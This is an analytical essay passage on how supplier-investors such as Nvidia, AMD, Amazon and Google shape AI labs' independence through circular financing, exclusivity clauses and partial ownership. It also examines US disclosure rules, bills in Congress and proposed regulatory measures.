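Flexibility is also expensive. Anthropic said its short-term computing in the third quarter cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Its computing bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in three months. The company plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply as it becomes available, accepting some lock-in to save money.

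### Do several supplier-investors make a lab freer?

A lab with several suppliers gets better terms on new orders because each supplier knows the lab can buy elsewhere. Nvidia invested in Anthropic, and AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy AMD shares, partly to compete for valuable customers.

Having more investors does less for a lab's independence if most of them also want to sell it something. OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which closed in March 2026, included up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to inter.capital. Amazon and Nvidia promised up to 66% of the round. The share rises to as much as 90% with SoftBank, whose developer, SB Energy, will be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio. If OpenAI wanted to buy less computing, hardly any large investor in that round would have a clear interest in agreeing.

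In a slump, each additional supplier is mostly another creditor. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up, and spending less with one doesn't reduce what it owes the others. Several creditors can also be harder to deal with than one, since each may refuse to postpone payment unless the rest do too.

TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Using chips from all four protects a lab against any one designer's prices, but gives it almost no protection against a shutdown at TSMC. A lab with several supplier-investors has more choice over where to place its next order, but not much more freedom to buy less.

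### When a supplier owns part of its customer

Economists have studied partial ownership between suppliers and customers for decades, because a small stake can give a company a reason to favour some customers or shut out rivals. *Partial Vertical Ownership* (Greenlee and Raskovich, 2006) analyses customers that own shares in a supplier, as OpenAI and Meta may come to do with AMD.

In a simple version of the model, two labs buy equally from a single chipmaker that charges both the same price. A chip costs $20,000 to make and sells for $50,000. One lab then gets a 10% share of the chipmaker's profits, which works like a rebate and makes it want more chips. The chipmaker responds by raising its price to about $51,600. The lab with shares gets back about $3,200 per chip, so it pays $48,400 after the rebate, while its rival pays the full $51,600. The average is still $50,000, and the labs together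 buy as many chips as before, but the lab with shares buys more of them and its rival buys fewer.

Smaller labs could buy from Nvidia if AMD raised its prices, so AMD's warrants are much less harmful than in the model. The same arrangement at Nvidia would be more worrying.

Nadav Levy, Yossi Spiegel and David Gilo (2018), in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure*, studied companies that take a stake in a supplier or customer and use it to shut out rivals. A partial owner can have a stronger reason to do this than a full owner, because it bears only part of the damage to the business it partly owns. For example, a cloud provider might control a lab through a 20% stake and make it refuse a cheaper rival. If the refusal costs the lab $1 billion and brings the provider $600 million of extra profit, the provider bears $200 million of the lab's loss and gains $400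 million overall. If it owned the whole lab, it would lose $400 million, so it would let the lab switch.

The argument depends on the investor controlling the target. The three economists found that the profit from such a stake also depends on who owned the target before and how well its governance protects other shareholders. Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic, so they can't simply order it to refuse a rival's chips. But a contract can keep a rival's chips out without votes, as the Ohio clause does by excluding AMD from most of the campus.

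A cloud provider can also favour a lab it partly owns when it allocates capacity. Amazon makes about 30 cents of profit per dollar of rent and owns 14.6% of Anthropic. If it had idle machines and turned away $1 billion of business from a rival lab, it would lose $300 million in profit. Anthropic would have to gain more than $2 billion for Amazon to come out ahead, so this would rarely make sense. When machines are scarce, however, Anthropic would rent the capacity at the same price. Amazon would then lose nothing by turning the rival away, so even a small stake could lead it to serve Anthropic first.

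### What this means for smaller labs

Amazon owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its stakes give it no simple reason to favour one over the other. A small lab in which Amazon owns nothing is more exposed to such favouritism. Cen and colleagues note a worry that deals among the dominant companies make them "kingmakers", able to pick which labs succeed.

There is little direct evidence that suppliers favour the companies they invest in, because they don't publish lists of the customers they turn away. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chips were scarce, CoreWeave got large early supplies soon after Nvidia had invested in it. That is consistent with favouritism, but CoreWeave also had data centres ready, and Nvidia had its own reasons to support cloud companies that don't design competing chips. Nvidia has said it allocates chips fairly.

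Smaller labs can still find computing capacity. SpaceX rents it to Reflection AI, a start-up, as well as to Anthropic and Google, according to 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. But Nvidia has invested in Reflection, so this is weak evidence about labs without a chipmaker's investment. Nvidia's support for neoclouds probably helps those labs, because neoclouds rent chips to companies that couldn't build their own data centres.

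Small labs are least able to cope when a supplier fails to deliver. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller lab because it had spread its computing over several providers. A lab that rents from a single neocloud and has written its software only for CUDA has to find another provider with available Nvidia chips while other stranded customers are looking for them too.

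## What must be disclosed now and what regulators could add

Outsiders can judge a supplier's influence over a lab only from what the companies publish. In the United States, securities law requires most of this disclosure by making listed companies publish facts that are "material" to investors. The Supreme Court ruled in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A supplier's right to advance notice of a lab's releases might matter a great deal to a safety regulator and still not be material, because it hardly changes what the lab's shares are worth.

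### What US rules already require

Six requirements bear on circular financing. They come from US accounting standards, the SEC's rules on prompt reporting, and the SEC's Regulation S-K, which covers disclosure outside the financial statements.

| Requirement | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Material contracts | What has the company signed outside its ordinary business? | Most supply contracts, and details that the company blacks out |
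| Related-person dealings above $120,000 | Does the company trade with its own directors, executives or large shareholders? | Large shareholders without votes |
| Customers with at least 10% of revenue | Do sales depend on a few buyers? | The buyers' names, and whether the seller funded them |
| Known trends | What does management already expect to change the results? | Anything management considers unlikely or too small |
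| Guarantees | How much might the company have to pay for others? | How likely it is to pay, and often for whom |
| Off-balance-sheet entities | What could the company lose in vehicles outside its accounts? | Most terms of the vehicle's other contracts |

A listed company has four business days to report a material contract outside its ordinary business, which is why Nvidia and AMD published the main terms of the Ohio guarantee and the OpenAI warrant so quickly. Ordinary purchases are mostly exempt unless the company depends heavily on the contract. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits in Anthropic's first filing includes two office leases, a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but none of the cloud contracts behind the $276.2 billion of minimum payments. The prospectus gives investors the totals and the main ways to leave those contracts, but not the full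 terms.

The rule on related persons covers anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, but it can miss investors who hold non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, but the rule may not cover either of them if they hold only Class N shares. The accounting standard on related parties also relies mostly on votes, although it can cover a company with enough influence over another's policies. Anthropic disclosed a lot about both investors anyway, but another lab could use the same share structure to disclose less.

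Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold. That would make little difference here, since the deals are worth billions of dollars. Replacing "voting shares" with "shares" would have a much larger effect.

Until 2020, the SEC required most listed companies to publish a table of their contractual payments, grouped by when they fell due. Anthropic has not published a yearly schedule of its minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the old table would have provided some of that information.

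### Labs that are still private

None of these rules applies to a private company until it has 2,000 shareholders, not counting employees who received their shares as pay. OpenAI could therefore raise $122 billion without publishing its accounts. Large private fundraising is normal in the United States, where companies raised nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025 under the most common exemption from registration.

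Most official information about OpenAI's deals comes from the listed companies it made them with. AMD's filing shows how OpenAI earns AMD shares, but no filing shows whether OpenAI has promised Amazon or Nvidia a say in its decisions.

Britain and the EU are stricter in one respect, because they require most limited companies to publish annual accounts whether or not their shares trade. A British neocloud such as Nscale must file its accounts within nine months of the end of its financial year. These accounts show debts and results but rarely the contract terms that affect a lab's independence.

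### What Anthropic blacked out

A company can remove a detail from a published contract if it treats the detail as private and judges it immaterial. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission first, though SEC staff can challenge the removal afterwards. Anthropic withheld the price of each group of chips, several prices at which notes convert into shares, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's.

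Anthropic can reasonably argue that the targets no longer matter much to investors. When Anthropic filed in October, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo reported, but Google has since paid part of its money early. The $10 billion Google has yet to pay and Amazon's remaining $15 billion together equal about a tenth of the cash Anthropic held after its November share sales. The targets matter much more for judging Anthropic's independence, which the redaction rule does not take into account. Outsiders could use a date and a revenue figure to check whether Anthropic released models just before it needed to meet a target.

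The case for disclosing chip prices is weaker. If Anthropic published what it pays Broadcom for chips, competitors such as Nvidia and AMD would know exactly what price to beat, and Broadcom's other customers could use the figure to negotiate their own prices. The figure would be much less useful to outsiders studying the labs' independence.

### Two sides of the same deal

During the telecom boom, an investor could learn more about Lucent's financing of Winstar from Winstar's filings than from Lucent's. Lucent offered Winstar $2 billion, more than two years of Winstar's revenue, so Winstar had to explain the arrangement in detail. Spread over five years, the Winstar work came to little more than 1% of Lucent's annual sales of around $30 billion, so Lucent could report its lending to customers mainly as a total. Lucent's pressure on Winstar to place orders at the end of a quarter became widely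 known only through the bankruptcy trustee's lawsuit.

The same imbalance exists in AI, but when the smaller company is private its side of the story is missing.

| Deal | Published by the supplier | Published by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Ohio guarantee for OpenAI | Trigger, $105bn cap, start and end, but not the guaranteed value of each phase | Nothing comparable |
| Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity | A total for neoclouds, $36bn at the end of July 2026 | Nvidia's name, an initial value of $6.3bn and an end date of April 2032 |
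| AMD's warrant to OpenAI | Price, delivery targets and share-price targets | Nothing comparable |
| Amazon's remaining $15bn for Anthropic | Milestones that depend on Amazon's deliveries | The contract, with the capacity milestones blacked out |

CoreWeave's shareholders need to know about Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment, but the sum is only about a tenth of Nvidia's profit in one quarter. Investors who want to know which neoclouds Nvidia's promises depend on have to collect each company's filings separately, and some neoclouds may not file at all.

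Published accounts of Amazon's milestones still give different impressions of which company can delay the money, which shows why it helps to have disclosure from both sides.

### Proposals in Congress

The AUDIT AI Act comes closest to addressing circular financing directly. Democratic senators Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and Republican senators John Kennedy and Mike Rounds introduced it on 19 November 2026. According to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026), listed non-financial companies would have to identify the separate entities and financing arrangements behind their AI infrastructure, including leases and guarantees. The SEC could also require them to disclose ownership stakes, debts and main counterparties. Companies with a lot of AI business would add a standard section on risks such as relying on a few compute providers.

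The bill would also require companies with no AI governance policy or board committee on AI to explain why. It would order the SEC to study whether accounts properly reflect training costs and the useful life of AI equipment. Robert Jackson, a former SEC commissioner, and Paul Munter, a former SEC chief accountant, support the bill. Warner told Politico that circular investment was one of the concerns behind it.

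The bill would give investors in Nvidia or Oracle a clearer view of what depends on OpenAI. It would not make OpenAI publish anything, and the parts described so far do not require anyone to report a supplier's rights over a lab. The bill had no number when Faisal (2026) reported on it in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*. It would give the SEC 180 days to write the rules, and Warner wanted to pass an AI safety bill first.

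Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act in June. Under the bill, the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, would collect data from banks, insurers and private lenders on their loans to AI companies and their shares in them, and a council of financial regulators would publish the findings (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act*, 2026). Warren had asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in January to begin such an inquiry, but the Treasury did not confirm that it would.

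Collecting data from lenders would help with private labs, because a bank's loan to OpenAI's landlord appears on the bank's books whether or not OpenAI is listed. Fed governor Lisa Cook warned in November 2025 that unexpected losses become more likely when the size and complexity of lending are not transparent, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). But Nvidia is not a financial company, so the bill as described would miss the supplier guarantees that make many of the loans possible.

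In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a third measure, under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC has power over private companies as well as listed ones, so OpenAI would have to answer questions about its financing if Congress included them in the requirements.

All three measures would lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Their chances may improve then, because Democrats take control of Congress and want action on AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, would be in line to lead it. The bills would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The AUDIT AI Act has a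 better chance than Warren's because it has two Republican sponsors.

### What the SEC and the accounting board are doing

The SEC is checking AI companies' disclosures more closely while proposing to require less disclosure in general. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency's main concern was accurate disclosure of material information, and that where companies failed to provide it, "enforcement will be present" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Enforcement deals with breaches of the current rules, so it can't make Nvidia name a customer if the rules let it report only a total.

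SEC chair Paul Atkins wants shorter filings. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he argued in January 2026 that companies publish a great deal of immaterial information, quoting the Northway ruling's warning about burying shareholders in an "avalanche" of it. He ordered a review of all the regulation's requirements. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements* (2026) covers two proposals from May. One would make it easier for listed companies to raise money. The other would fit reporting duties to a company's size and maturity, letting more than 80% of listed companies disclose less. Nvidia and Amazon are far too large to benefit, but some neoclouds might be small enough.

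Another proposal from the SEC (2026) would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. It could affect circular financing more than the other proposals, because the promises companies make in these deals grow fast. Apart from the Ohio deal, Nvidia's guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in July 2026 to about $13 billion in October. If Nvidia had reported only in July and January, investors might not have learned of this increase until early 2027. They would still have known about the Ohio guarantee, because Nvidia had to announce it separately.

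The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, could also act without Congress. In 2022 it required buyers to disclose programmes in which a bank pays their suppliers early and the buyers repay the bank later, because investors had struggled to see those debts. A similar standard could require sellers to disclose the funding they give their buyers. The FASB's rules apply only to companies that publish accounts under US standards, but they cover every industry, so it would not need to define an "AI company".

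### What AI safety laws ask

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to private labs. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they review decisions to deploy a model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require them to disclose who funds them, whether funding depends on a release, or whether a supplier can use a model before the lab has approved it.

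The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also leaves out financing. Under its safety chapter, companies should give the staff responsible for managing risk enough money and computing, but they don't have to disclose where the company gets its money. The documentation form in the transparency chapter covers the computing and energy used in training but not the contracts for them.

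These laws regulate models and how a lab handles their risks, while securities law protects investors. If a lab were private, a clause giving a cloud provider a veto over a safety pause could therefore fall outside both. SB 53 would be a sensible place to close that gap, since its revenue threshold already covers the leading labs. It also has a better rule on redactions, which requires a lab that cuts something from a published safety document to describe what it removed, justify the cut and keep the full text for five years.

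### Six possible additions

**Sales to customers the seller has funded.** A chipmaker would report how much of its revenue came from companies in which it holds shares or warrants, or whose debts it guarantees. Investors and central banks would use this to judge how much demand exists without the chipmaker's support. The chipmaker already has records of its customers and of the companies it supports, so matching them would take little work. But the figure would miss much of the labs' demand, because labs mostly rent chips. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips, $10 billion of them to neoclouds it has funded and $60 billion to large cloud providers, which use half of theirs to serve labs it has funded. Direct sales to funded customers are 10% of revenue, but 40% of the chips serve companies the chipmaker funds.

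A useful rule would require sellers to disclose the larger figure wherever they know who will use the chips. AMD has to know this for OpenAI, because purchases by authorised cloud companies count towards OpenAI's warrant. Neither figure would show how many chips the labs would have bought without supplier funding, which will probably become clear only if that funding is cut.

US accounting standards already require companies to disclose the maximum amount they could pay under their guarantees. Regulators could also require a worst-case total that combines this figure with a company's other promises and splits the sum by customer. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees, $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds and $109.7 billion of securities come to about $260 billion. OpenAI accounts for $105 billion (89%) of the guarantees, and Nvidia also agreed to buy $30 billion of its shares. Banks and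 credit-rating agencies would use the split most, because separate promises to the same lab would probably cause losses at the same time.

This would cost almost nothing, since Nvidia's accountants must already have the numbers. A maximum can mislead, though, because the guarantees take effect only as builders finish each project, as EconoTimes noted, and a new tenant would reduce any payment. Nvidia could also disclose what it would pay if every guaranteed site found new tenants at half the guaranteed value. For $90 billion of guaranteed leases, that would be $45 billion.

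Regulators could require a lab or its supplier to disclose any payment that depends on installing the supplier's chips, reaching a revenue target or listing the lab's shares. Other shareholders would learn when the money might stop, and safety researchers could compare release dates with target dates. Labs would object that disclosing revenue targets would show competitors how much they expect to sell. Publishing each target a year after it was due would remove most of that harm and still allow the comparison. A cluster of releases just before target dates would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the targets influenced the releases, because the disclosures wouldn't show whether anyone mentioned them in release meetings.

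**Exclusivity terms.** Rival chipmakers, competition authorities and the lab's own investors need to know how much of the lab's future business is closed to other suppliers, and for how long. Disclosure would do little harm, because rivals already learn of most exclusive deals when a lab turns them away. Nvidia announced the Ohio clause itself but left the exceptions vague, so the rule should cover exceptions too. A contract can also discourage switching without an exclusivity clause. AMD's last batch of shares could make OpenAI reluctant to buy elsewhere, even though it is free to do so.

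**Suppliers' rights over the lab.** A lab would publish one list, mainly for trustees, employees and regulators, of each supplier's votes, board or observer seats, vetoes, licences, access to information and rights to end a contract or demand early payment. Anthropic has published many of these terms, but they are spread across several hundred pages. OpenAI has not, so this rule would achieve the most if it covered labs above a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does, instead of listed companies. The list would not have helped readers predict the events of November 2023 at OpenAI, because Microsoft's main advantage was that it could offer jobs and chips to the staff.

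Regulators could require a lab to adopt written rules for safety decisions that could cost a supplier that has invested in it money. Anyone with a duty to that supplier would stay out of the decision, and the lab would log every message from the supplier about it. The directors and any outside reviewer could read the log later. If OpenAI had kept such a log during its September 2026 pause, an investigator could quickly check whether Oracle or Microsoft had asked it to hurry.

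The rules should delay only decisions to release a model or restart training. OpenAI tells its staff to halt a run if they can't explain an alarm within 30 minutes, and nobody should have to check for conflicts of interest before halting it. The log would miss pressure that nobody writes down, and founders with large shareholdings would still have their own reasons to release early.

The first two additions would mainly help investors, and they cost little enough that the SEC or the FASB could adopt them without new evidence of harm. The last two matter most directly for independence, but securities regulators have the least reason to require them. They fit better in a safety law, which covers private labs and doesn't depend on what affects a share price.

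### Objections

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep chip prices confidential but a weak reason to hide that a veto exists. A regulator could let a lab withhold a number but require it to describe the clause, as SB 53 does for safety documents. The regulator could also receive the full contract in confidence, as the FTC did in its study of cloud partnerships. The FTC's published report showed that this method is useful, but its main weakness was that readers could not tell which company had which right.

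Atkins's complaint about long filings is serious here. The underwriting section of Anthropic's prospectus starts on page 316 and the financial statements come after page 334, so few people who bought the shares can have read it all. But a disclosure can be useful even if few people read it. Rijo found the Broadcom notes' 9% interest rate in an exhibit on the day Anthropic filed, and lenders and other journalists could then use it. Most of the additions are single numbers or short lists, and the SEC could make room for them by dropping some of the immaterial items Atkins has in mind.

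The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure doesn't change the deal. Investors bought $91.6 billion of Anthropic's shares even though it had warned them about its conflicts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They may have judged, correctly, that the conflicts were good for profits, since a lab that never delays a model could be worth more to shareholders, at least until something goes wrong. Investors therefore can't be relied on to punish a loss of independence that mainly harms other people.

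Publicity can still affect a supplier. Nvidia's shares fell when the press reported its larger plan for OpenAI, and it later signed a much smaller guarantee, though much of the reduction came from covering fewer buildings. Disclosure is more likely to protect independence by showing regulators and employees where to intervene than by putting pressure on suppliers.

### Stronger measures

A ban on long exclusivity clauses would directly reduce lock-in, but it could also make data centres more expensive to finance. Suppose Nvidia's guarantee cuts the interest on $50 billion of OpenAI's data-centre debt by two percentage points, and Nvidia would not offer it without the clause. The guarantee is worth $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over a five-year generation of chips. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation, so OpenAI would be better off without the clause if competition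 from AMD and others cut its chip costs by more than about 3%.

OpenAI may have accepted such a clause because it needed the building soon and could not raise the money alone. A time limit would keep most of the benefit. If exclusivity ended after five years, Nvidia could still sell the first generation of chips that its guarantee helped to finance, and AMD could compete to supply the second. Competition authorities can already challenge an exclusive contract that shuts out rivals, but they have to prove the harm case by case, which takes years. A fixed limit would be faster but would sometimes forbid a harmless deal.

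Limiting suppliers' vetoes and their right to use unreleased models would deal better with the cases on record, including Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, than banning suppliers' votes. Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic now, and Microsoft had none on OpenAI's board in 2023. A ban on votes might even give a false sense of safety, because suppliers would still have influence through contracts, licences and the next round of funding. British listing rules have a similar weakness, because they require an independent check on large deals with a shareholder only if it controls at least 20% of the votes.

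Regulators could go further and bar cloud providers from owning shares in labs they host, much as auditors may not own shares in their clients. This would end the conflict of interest, but it would hurt young labs that other investors won't fund. Anthropic could replace the money today, but a lab at the stage Anthropic had reached in 2023 might not survive without it. Labs may also resist, as Anthropic did when the US Justice Department briefly tried to make Google sell its Anthropic shares.

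A narrower measure would require suppliers to give a lab an extra year to make the minimum payments due during a safety pause. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, so a three-month pause would defer about $8.5 billion. At 5% interest, the delay would cost the suppliers about $0.4 billion. They could easily afford it, but Anthropic would gain little, because it has plenty of cash and would still owe the full amount. OpenAI might gain more.

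A pause would be much cheaper only if suppliers cancelled part of the bill. Three months of Anthropic's research computing costs about $13 billion at next year's average rate, and no supplier would give that up for nothing. Labs would probably pay for the option through higher rent. A lab short of money could also call an ordinary slump a safety pause, so the clause would work only if regulators or independent testers could confirm why the lab had stopped.
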